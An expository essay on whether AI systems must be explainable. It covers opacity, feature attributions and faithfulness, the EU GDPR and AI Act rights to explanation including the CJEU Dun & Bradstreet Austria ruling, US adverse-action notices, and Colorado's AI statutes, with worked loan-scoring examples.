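# Must AI systems be explainable to their users and to society?

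## What explaining an AI system means, and who asks for it

An AI system is explainable to someone if that person can get an account of why it gave a particular output, in terms they can understand and use. Some early systems met this condition fairly easily. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, used handwritten rules and could list those that led to a diagnosis. Most AI systems in use today have learned from data instead, and often even their makers cannot explain why they gave a particular output. Banks, hospitals and courts use them anyway, so explainability is now a question for law and ethics as well as engineering.

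Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because a model puts her risk of not repaying above the bank's limit. An *explanation* would tell her why the model put her risk so high, for example because her debts were large for her income. *Transparency* means disclosure about the system, such as the fact that software scored her application, or how the bank tested that software. She may learn all this without learning anything about her own refusal. A *justification* would show that the refusal was right under the rules that govern lending. If the model had learned to associate a foreign birthplace with high risk, "you were born abroad" would be a correct explanation of the refusal but not a justification for it.

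### How a learned model reaches an output

The model behind the bank's estimate is a calculation that turns several numbers (income, debts, date of birth) into one. The result also depends on the model's *weights*, which are numbers it acquires in training. Training starts from arbitrary weights. A computer runs the records of past borrowers through the calculation, compares each result with what the borrower did, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first trained in much the same way, except that its inputs are pieces of text and its output is a probability for each possible next piece.

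Anyone can follow the calculation when there are only two weights. Suppose the risk score is 0.5 times the applicant's debts minus 0.1 times her yearly income, both in thousands of euros, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 2. An applicant with debts of 12,000 and an income of 30,000 scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the bank refuses her. Here the weights give the reason for the refusal. They also show that she would have avoided it with debts of 10,000 or an income of 40,000, since either would have brought her score down to 2.

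A neural network puts layers of intermediate quantities between the inputs and the score. Each quantity is a weighted sum of everything in the layer before, usually followed by a step such as replacing negative results with zero. The effect of any single weight therefore depends on the other weights and on the applicant. Another 1,000 euros of debt might raise one person's score and leave another's unchanged. If the bank printed the weights of a large network, the applicant would receive millions of numbers and could not point to any one of them as the place where her debts counted against her.

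The engineers are in a better position, but less so than one might expect. They chose the network's structure and training data, and they can look up every weight. But Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that networks often form representations of abstract properties that do not line up with individual weights, so someone who knows every weight can still miss what would explain the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

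### Three sources of opacity

Size and form only partly explain why people cannot see how a system works. In a 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of it. A company or state may keep its system secret, most people lack the expertise to read code, and machine-learning algorithms at scale remain opaque even to an expert with full access. She separated them because each calls for a different remedy. If the bank hides its two-weight formula, a court can order it to publish the formula, and if the applicant cannot read it, an adviser can help her. Neither remedy would do much to make a large neural network understandable.

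The problem can also arise without a neural network. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) describes HART, a model that police in Durham, England, used to forecast reoffending. It consists of hundreds of decision trees, or branching series of simple tests, with nearly 4.5 million decision points in total. A person could read any single test, but nobody could find the reason for a forecast by reading them all.

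*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's scheme from algorithms to the institutions that govern AI, and adds sources of opacity such as strategic behaviour by the regulated system. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) note that whoever chooses the model also chooses how much technical opacity comes with it. They regard banks, employers and agencies that make such decisions as agents of the public with interests of their own. Such an agent may cite trade secrets or the inscrutability of its software to hide poor or biased decisions. So complexity and secrecy, which Burrell separated, can reinforce each other in practice.

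### What a bank could disclose

Cofone and Strandburg also object to treating an algorithm as either disclosed or undisclosed. A bank could release very different kinds of information about the refused loan, and each would leave some questions unanswered.

| Disclosure | In the case of the loan | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That AI was used | A notice that software scored the application | Why the score was high |
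| Documentation | Where the training data came from, what the model predicts, how often it errs and for whom | Why this applicant got a refusal |
| Reasons for one decision | "Your debts are too high for your income" | Whether debts really drove the score |
| Chain of thought | If a language model assessed the application, the text it wrote for itself on the way to an answer | Whether that text reflects what produced the answer |
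| Weights | The numbers themselves, which an engineer can run and test | What the numbers mean, and what data they came from |
| Internal mechanism | An account of the steps inside the model, with experiments to confirm it | Whatever the experiments did not reach |

Providing one item in the table does not necessarily provide the ones above it. A bank that published its model's weights would still not have told the applicant why it refused her. Documentation is often more useful to a critic than the weights are. Cofone and Strandburg put special value on *error profiles*: how often the model marks down people who would have repaid, how often it passes people who then default, and how both rates differ between groups. Publishing these figures reveals no trade secret. In their view, a bank that cannot produce them has failed a minimum standard, even if its model is opaque, because computing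 an error rate does not require understanding the model.

### Who is asking

A system is opaque only in relation to a particular person. Zednik takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defined a system as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the facts that person would need to explain what the system does. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues sort the people around a system by role in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018). One of their examples is a loan, and Zednik works through the same example in detail.

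The clerk who uses a bank's loan system has to know how to enter a date of birth and which output to pass on. A credit officer in the back office has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. The applicant wants to know which of her circumstances counted, so that she can dispute the decision or do better next time. Earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the model may ask what data the bank holds about them and demand its deletion, although deleting a record doesn't change a neural network until someone retrains it. A regulator asks whether the model treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. Engineers need to find the internal variables that the calculation depends on before they can fix what the regulator objects to.

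Zednik concludes from this that the credit officer, the applicant and the regulator need explanations that refer to things in the world, such as incomes, debts and birthplaces, and to the patterns among them that the model has learned. They do not need to look inside the model, which is mainly a task for the engineers and for outside experts who study how such models work.

Some of these interests conflict. Tomsett and colleagues mention a lender's worry that an applicant who understands the system too well will game it by lowering her risk score without becoming a safer borrower. Cofone and Strandburg think lenders overstate the danger. An applicant can't change her birthplace, and if she pays off her debts after learning that they count, she has done what the bank should want.

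The public also has a claim to an explanation, though it never sees an individual file. It can ask whether the bank's model makes good decisions overall and whether its mistakes fall more on some groups than on others. Where publishing further detail would do real harm, Cofone and Strandburg would give it to independent auditors, an expert agency, or a court that limits who may read it. They add that these intermediaries have their own conflicts of interest, which can depend, for instance, on who pays the auditor.

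A person who asks a chatbot for advice is in several of these positions at once, because she types the question, decides what to do with the answer, and is affected by the result.

### Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and faithfulness

If the bank wants to give the applicant reasons, it could switch to an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output, like the formula with two weights. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no single definition of interpretability will fit every field. In some fields it helps to use only a few variables, while in others it helps to impose a rule, such as never letting the estimated risk fall when debts rise.

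Alternatively, the bank could keep its opaque model and add a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. One common type, *feature attribution*, measures how much each input contributed to the output. The applicant might read that her debts account for most of her score and her age for very little. A program can estimate these contributions by slightly altering her data many times and recording how the score changes. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a difference in her data that would have changed the decision, such as debts of 10,000 euros instead of 12,000.

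Post-hoc explanations can give little information. An attribution identifies the inputs that mattered but not what the model did with them, and Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different results for the same prediction. Rudin gives an example from image recognition, where attributions are maps that highlight parts of the picture. For one photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

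Explanations can also be wrong. The *faithfulness* of an explanation is the degree to which it reflects what produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to explain its verdicts. It highlights random content words when its verdict is right and random punctuation marks when its verdict is wrong. People would do better with these explanations than without them, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors. Yet the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system reached any verdict. Readers' satisfaction and success therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. That requires testing the model, for instance by deleting the inputs that the explanation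 names as decisive and checking whether the output changes.

Rudin holds that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched everything the opaque model computes could replace it. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, but they would measure faithfulness by degrees and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose and the kind of case. They also warn that any claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs checking. Both sides have a point about the loan. An explanation can be right about one applicant without capturing the whole model. But if the bank's explanations agree with its model 90 percent of the time, the applicant cannot tell from that figure whether her case is among the 10 percent where they disagree.

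Language models make the problem more acute because they produce fluent reasons on request. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that these reasons can persuade people without capturing the computation behind the answer, and that the available tests of whether they capture it rely on different assumptions and can disagree.

Looking inside the model offers a stricter check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment on one of Anthropic's Claude models. Researchers asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that an internal pattern associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably have failed if they had been wrong about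 the intermediate step. But this kind of tracing takes a lot of human work for each question.

A newer Anthropic method uses far fewer resources. One copy of a model turns one of the model's internal states into a few phrases of English, a second copy tries to rebuild the state from those phrases, and training rewards a close match. The rebuilt states captured roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. Šekrst and Geld object that a close match shows only that the phrases identify the state, much as a nickname can identify a person while describing him wrongly. Anthropic's researchers supported their main findings with other methods. Without that extra step, a reader can't tell whether a plausible description is faithful.

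### Reasons for demanding explanations, and replies

The most familiar reason for demanding explanations is that decisions can be wrong. People who cannot see how a decision was made may never suspect an error, and so, *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) argues, they will not contest it. Another reason is respect. A legitimate authority owes reasons to the people it decides about, and *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that opaque decisions can threaten their autonomy even when the decisions are excellent. For Barez and colleagues, the reason is safety, since a system can behave well in tests while its internal workings would lead it to fail or do harm later. Another worry is that people who rely on answers nobody can explain will lose the understanding they would need to check those answers or go beyond them.

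Critics of the demand reply that it can reduce accuracy, because the best-performing model for a task may be opaque. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an overview on the OECD's website, treats this trade-off as common, while Rudin calls it a myth for many kinds of data. Critics also point out that human judges and loan officers cannot fully account for their decisions either, so asking more of machines would be a double standard. Explanations can mislead, and a convincing false one may be worse than none. And if thorough testing shows that a system decides well, perhaps nobody needs to know how.

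## A refused phone contract in Austria and the European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It requires organisations to tell people something about how a computer decided about them, even if the system performs well in tests. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much the law required. A dispute in Vienna over a phone contract that would have cost ten euros a month eventually brought the question before the Union's highest court.

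### What the regulation provides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision when a contract makes it necessary, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises it and provides safeguards. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person state her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

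Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to give a person "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, along with the decision's significance and expected consequences for her. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from her directly, Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else, and Article 15 when she asks what it holds about her.

None of these articles mentions an explanation. The word appears in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble that includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the proper safeguards. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but are not binding.

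This mismatch set off a dispute in 2017. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to explanation of automated decisions. As Loredan recounts in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, they found at most a right to be informed. Under that right, a lender could describe how its scoring works in general without explaining why it turned down a particular applicant. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same journal that the GDPR's articles establish a right to explanation without Recital 71, because information is meaningful only if it enables people to use their other rights. Loredan also finds a right to explanation in the regulation, and thinks Wachter and her colleagues gave the recital too little weight.

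According to Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, an appeal court in Amsterdam and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court held that companies had to disclose only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases. Such figures can mislead an individual. Górski notes that income might carry half the weight in a credit model overall, while one applicant's credit history decides her case.

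It was also unclear who had to give the explanation. Credit agencies calculate scores, but their customers decide whether to refuse an applicant, so an agency could argue that it had made no decision. The Court of Justice rejected that defence in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. It held that the score itself counts as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

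### CK against Dun & Bradstreet

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman whom the court papers call CK. A mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with her because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her.

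In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting", and the court found that she could not understand from this how her score had been calculated. The ruling became final, but the agency supplied nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and she sued again when the city refused because it considered that the agency had already done enough.

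The Vienna Administrative Court now had to determine what the agency must hand over, and it appointed an expert. The expert said the agency should provide at least CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. It should also supply a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. She had good reason to check, because the score the agency had shown her indicated very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had marked her as unable to pay ten euros a month.

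In February 2022 the Vienna court paused the case and sent the Court of Justice a long list of questions. It asked what makes information meaningful, whether CK must be able to verify the information, and what should happen when the information includes trade secrets or other people's data.

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the automated decision-making mechanism works and of its result. It compared language versions of the article. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch has a word for "useful" and the Romanian one for "relevant", and the Court treated these senses as complementary. It also considered the article's purpose, reasoning that people cannot make full use of their right to contest automated decisions unless they first understand the reasons for them. A company must explain, concisely and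 intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

A company therefore cannot simply send a complex formula. It also cannot describe every step of the calculation, since that would be neither concise nor easy to understand. The person must be able to see which of her data the company used. A company whose model is hard to explain has the same duty as any other. The Court suggested that for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. CK can also demand the profile on which the operator relied, and if it differed from the "equal weighting" result, the agency must explain the difference.

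Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

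CK is entitled to an account of the rule actually applied. The expert had proposed that the agency also give her a year of other people's scores so that she could test that account, but the Court did not require this. An authority or a court may have to test it for her. This is a weakness, because the agency's first account was easy to understand and reassuring, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that it was false.

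### What an explanation is for

The ruling does not entitle CK to the phone contract, but the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has given an influential argument that an explanation still matters. She bases the right to an explanation on what she calls "informed self-advocacy". Institutions make decisions about people's work, credit and benefits, and people need to be able to look after their own interests within them. Someone who knows the rules can arrange her affairs to meet them before a decision, and can spot a mistake and demand its correction afterwards. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that Vredenburgh regards the ability to contest decisions as central to self-advocacy.

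*AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024), a philosophical blog post from Cardiff University, makes a similar argument about university admissions. A rejected applicant who learns that her gender or her taste in music counted against her knows that the university treated her unfairly. A school pupil who knows that maths grades and community service count can work on both in advance. The pupil would benefit from knowing this even if the university never made a mistake, which is a reply to critics who think that sufficiently accurate decisions need no explanation. The post also argues that if complex AI decisions cannot be explained, as some object, nobody should use such AI for decisions this important.

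Critics doubt that explanations of algorithms can do what Vredenburgh wants, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* cites two such critiques. Taylor (2024) argues that explanations may ignore the context of a decision or miss the factors that made the difference. Grote and Paulo (2025) object that most people lack the statistical literacy and knowledge of the field needed to interpret explanations correctly. Counterfactuals appear to avoid some of these objections, since understanding "with one late payment fewer you would have passed" requires no statistics. But the paper also requires that the information give the person a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked.

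### A refusal worked through

A small example shows how far such information goes. Suppose a lender gives every applicant 500 points, adds 0.05 points for each euro of monthly income and 20 points for each year at the current address, and deducts 60 points for each late payment. Applicants need 520 points. One applicant earns 1,800 euros a month, has lived at her address for one year and has paid late twice. Her score is

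500 + 0.05 × 1,800 + 20 × 1 − 60 × 2 = 500 + 90 + 20 − 120 = 490,

so the lender refuses her. The average applicant earns 2,400 euros, has five years at the same address and half a late payment, and scores 500 + 120 + 100 − 30 = 690.

A feature attribution divides the 200-point difference between these two scores among the three inputs. Each input's share is her value minus the average, multiplied by the points per unit. For late payments, this is −60 × (2 − 0.5) = −90.

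| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Attribution | Change that would be enough by itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income | 1,800 | 2,400 | −30 | 600 euros more (score 520) |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | −80 | A year and a half more (score 520) |
| Late payments | 2 | 0.5 | −90 | One fewer (score 550) |

Late payments have the largest attribution, and a lender that had to name one reason would probably name them. One fewer would also have been enough for a pass, but she cannot undo a late payment. The easiest change may be to stay at her current address, since another eighteen months there without a new late payment would bring her to 520. A raise of 600 euros would also be enough, although income has the smallest attribution of the three. This is because the attributions measure her distance from the average applicant, who is well above the pass mark, while she needs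 only 30 more points to pass. Which change is easiest depends on facts that are not in the formula, such as whether her lease is about to end.

The order of the reasons also depends on the average applicant she is compared with, even when her details and the lender's rule stay the same. If applicants averaged one late payment instead of half of one, her late payments would account for only −60 points, and her short time at the address would become the main reason at −80.

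She still could not tell whether the rule is fair. The points for years at an address count against people who have recently arrived in the country and anyone who had to leave a violent home. People who move often may repay less reliably, or they may not, and the lender may have adopted the rule out of prejudice. The attribution is −80 and the counterfactual is eighteen months in both cases. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that if a model discriminates and an explanation correctly shows it, the explanation is faithful. To judge the rule, the applicant would need the repayment records of many borrowers and a legal standard to apply to them.

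Suppose she obtained the records and proved that time at an address has no bearing on repayment. If the lender then gave everyone the average 100 points for that item, her score would rise to 570 and she would pass. An applicant with three late payments but otherwise the same data would go from 430 to 510 and still fail. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proves that if the data about a person are correct and the decision about her is wrong, the model must be inaccurate somewhere. The converse does not hold, since the applicant with three late payments could find a real flaw in the model and still be refused.

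With a formula this simple, the attributions are at least exact, but for an opaque model a program usually has to estimate them. Inputs in real files also tend to be correlated. For instance, people with low incomes more often pay late. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If a lender retrains its model from a different random starting point, the "most important" reason for a refusal may change.

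### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Even after the SCHUFA ruling, it may not help someone whose application a clerk rejected after considering a score alongside several other documents. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further. It covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, makes on the basis of the system's output. The system must be a high-risk one from Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment and credit scoring, but Article 86 excludes the systems listed there for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

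An earlier draft gave people only the right to request an explanation. The Cardiff post compares this to the right to request that Google pay off your mortgage, which everyone already has but which doesn't oblige Google to do it.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, compares the wording of Article 86 with that of the GDPR. The GDPR refers to the logic of the processing, while Article 86 refers to the system's role and the main elements of the decision. On a narrow reading of Article 86, an employer could tell a rejected candidate that software had ranked her fortieth and that a manager had interviewed only the top twenty, without explaining how the software ranked candidates. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) accepts that Article 86 does not require a company to trace a decision to individual components of its system.

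Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski therefore concludes that the relevant provision for loans is Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals for much longer, but the directive lets European consumers demand a clear explanation of how the lender assessed them. This right applies if the assessment involved any automated processing, and the explanation must cover the logic and risks of that processing. Article 86 probably matters most to people rejected by private employers that use software to help them decide, since public bodies often have to give reasons anyway.

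It is less clear than it should be whether Article 86 has taken effect. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Its recitals mention delays in technical standards and national supervision. *Article 113* of the AI Act keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but lists exceptions, including the first three sections of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not listed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* therefore treats the right as in force since 2 August 2026. A briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the same date for all remaining provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone.

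However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, belongs to the postponed part of Chapter III. A deployer could therefore argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, and that the right applies to nothing until then. The text favours the earlier date, because the legislators specified the exceptions down to single paragraphs and did not include Chapter IX, and because a system can be "listed in Annex III" before the duties attached to the list begin. Still, a deployer that refuses an explanation today has a serious argument, and only a court can settle the matter.

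If the earlier date is right, the right to an explanation applies before the duties that would support it. The postponed part of the Act requires providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output, and it contains the rules on automatic logs. It also includes Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people that they use a high-risk system in decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2025) recorded that the Commission wanted to reschedule this duty. Until December 2027, the AI Act may therefore entitle a job applicant to an explanation without requiring the employer to tell her that it used a high-risk system in the decision.

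### Explanation or justification

Critics also doubt that these rights help people even when companies comply with them. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally satisfies the law and the consumer learns nothing she can use. He argues that the common explanation methods mainly help developers understand and improve their models. In one study, researchers showed lawyers the output of such methods, which highlighted the passages that had mattered most to a classification. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure what to make of it. Tax lawyers in another study found the explanations completely unlike anything they worked with, and a loan applicant is unlikely to get more out of a list showing how much each factor counted.

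Górski wants the right to explanation to include a justification. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasoning that supports it. A judge has to state the facts, cite the law and argue from them to her verdict, but nobody expects her to report what went on in her mind during the hearing. If she relies on an expert witness, she cannot merely write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that relies on a credit agency. He reports that the data protection authority in Berlin already requires a justification when automated processing is involved.

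For the refused applicant in the worked example, a justification would look quite different from the attributions. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate. Income clearly qualifies, and late payments presumably do too. The address would be harder to justify. The lender would have to argue that the length of a tenancy is an economic circumstance, and show that it predicts repayment well enough to be worth 20 points a year. The applicant could dispute both claims, and the only statistics they would need to understand are the lender's evidence on repayment.

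However, a justification alone would not be enough, and Górski does not propose dropping technical explanations altogether. Someone who writes a justification afterwards can leave out what caused the decision. A lender whose model penalises foreign birthplaces could still justify a refusal convincingly by citing the applicant's debts. Górski is working on software to help write such justifications, possibly with language models, and he acknowledges that those models can present false information as fact. The Court's requirement that companies explain the principles "actually applied" guards against misleading justifications, so it would still be needed alongside a duty to justify decisions.

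Douglas, a bioethicist, draws a more radical conclusion. Like Rudin, he distrusts post-hoc explanations. He considers them too unreliable to serve as a basis for overturning unfair decisions, and he would limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models. That might burden lenders less than it seems, since Górski reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough. But the lender in the example used an interpretable formula, and the applicant could follow every step without learning whether the rule was fair. Douglas would also stop automating decisions that depend on predicting what people will do, including whether a borrower will default. That would end automated credit decisions of the kind CK faced, whatever model the agency used.

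### Who holds the evidence

A company may also be willing to give honest reasons but not have them. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) points out that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence for it. One firm may supply the language model, another may build a hiring tool on it, and the employer then uses the tool. The employer's records often show what went into the AI service and what came out, but not which version of the model was running, what instructions and documents the tool gave it, or what thresholds the tool applied to the result. The supplier may have replaced the model by the time a rejected candidate complains.

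After the SCHUFA ruling, the GDPR can place the duty to explain on the credit agency, which has the formula, but Article 86 of the AI Act places it on the deployer, which may have only the output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces information through a chain of companies and finds that each depends on what the previous one discloses. The supplier of the underlying model publishes a summary and gives some documentation to the firm that builds the tool. That firm gives the employer instructions for use, and the human resources department must explain a rejection using whatever information has reached it.

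The logs that the AI Act will require may not close the gap. As *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out, the Act requires enough detail to detect risks and monitor the system, not to explain a decision to the person it affected. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers supply "explanation cards" under Article 13, which covers information for deployers, so that deployers can build their own explanations from them. But Article 13 has been postponed. For now, employers who want more information have to negotiate for it in their contracts with suppliers before they use the tool, because they can't later recover a model version or threshold that wasn't recorded.

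## Reasons for refusal in American law: credit notices and Colorado's AI statute

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, religion, sex and age. In 1976 Congress amended it to require American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons in writing. Lenders must also give reasons when they close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit. This duty applies regardless of how large a part a computer played in the decision, unlike the GDPR right that CK relied on.

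The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees these notices, explains their purpose and content in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Congress hoped that lenders who had to explain their refusals would discriminate less, and that applicants who learned the reasons could improve their finances or correct a mistake. Regulation B, which implements the act, therefore requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons. A lender may not simply write that an applicant fell short of its internal standards or that her score was too low.

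### How a lender turns a score into reasons

A lender that refuses an applicant because of a low total score needs a way to choose a few factors to give as reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require a particular method, but it describes two acceptable ones. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and names the factors on which she fell furthest short. The lender can use the average for all applicants or only for those who barely passed.

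The applicant in the earlier worked example, who needed 520 points, could get different reasons depending on which group the lender compares her with. Compared with all applicants, she did worst on late payments, so the lender would list those first. Suppose that the applicants who barely passed had, on average, a monthly income of 1,900 euros, two and a half years at their address and two late payments, which gives a score of 525. Compared with them, she lost 30 points on time at her address, 5 on income and none on late payments. The lender could name her short time at the address and leave out late payments. Regulation B would allow either notice. The second is probably more useful to her, because it compares her with people whose score she could soon reach.

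Either notice can be very short. The lender must accurately describe the factors it actually scored, even if their connection with repayment is obscure, as with the commentary's example of the age of the applicant's car. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" would be enough, and she would not learn that another eighteen months at the address would have got her the loan. If the lender uses a printed checklist and the real reason isn't on it, it must add that reason instead of ticking the nearest one.

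Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score, usually with up to four key factors that lowered it. The CFPB pointed out that these factors do not replace the reasons required under ECOA, since a lender may have refused someone for reasons unrelated to her credit score.

It is less clear whether the notices help applicants. The circular cites a 1976 Senate report and two appeal court rulings on their benefits, but these sources explain what Congress wanted and do not measure what applicants did after a refusal. Still, lenders have been able to produce such reasons on a large scale for decades, at least when they used simple scoring systems.

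### Complexity as an excuse

A lender with an opaque model can only estimate how much each factor counted against an applicant. The CFPB concluded in its 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it cannot then give specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The CFPB added in a footnote that a lender relying on post-hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

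In 2023 the agency issued another circular, this one about vague reasons. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what she bought or where she shopped, citing "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal left ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary in force, and Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions treats the federal notices as an existing duty. Regulation B makes no exception for models that a lender can't explain, so a court could still reach the same conclusion as the 2022 circular. Refused applicants can also sue under ECOA themselves. But lenders no longer have an official warning against using models they can't explain, and they may reasonably expect the agency to pay less attention to the issue.

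### Colorado's first AI act and its replacement

ECOA covers only credit. In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, education, insurance and health care. The law required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. Companies that used these systems also had to run risk management programmes, assess the systems' impact, and give people reasons for adverse decisions.

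Governor Jared Polis signed the act but worried publicly about its effect on the technology industry. Business groups called it vague and said it would burden small firms most. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in the spring of 2025. That August they considered a bill that would have let people who were rejected request a list of up to 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the decision, but they only postponed the act from February to June 2026. The Trump administration then criticised the act by name in an executive order, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado, arguing that the act violated the constitutional right to free speech.

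The Colorado General Assembly replaced the act before it took effect. The new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, legislators dropped elements including the duty of reasonable care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures.

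| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care, risk management programmes, impact assessments | None of these, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Notice after an adverse decision | The reasons, how far AI contributed, the type and source of the data | The decision and the role of the technology, with instructions for finding out about the data |
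| Challenging the decision | Correction of data and an appeal | Correction of data, and human review as far as "commercially reasonable" |

### What the 2026 act requires

The new act covers technology that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, if that output "materially influences" an important decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The act applies even if a human makes the final decision, so it is closer to Article 86 of the EU's AI Act than to the GDPR.

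An employer that uses such a tool must give notice beforehand, which it can do by posting a prominent public notice. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also tell her how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. She can ask the employer to correct wrong data, but not predictions or scores. She can also request a review by a trained person who has the authority to override the decision and does not default to the tool's output.

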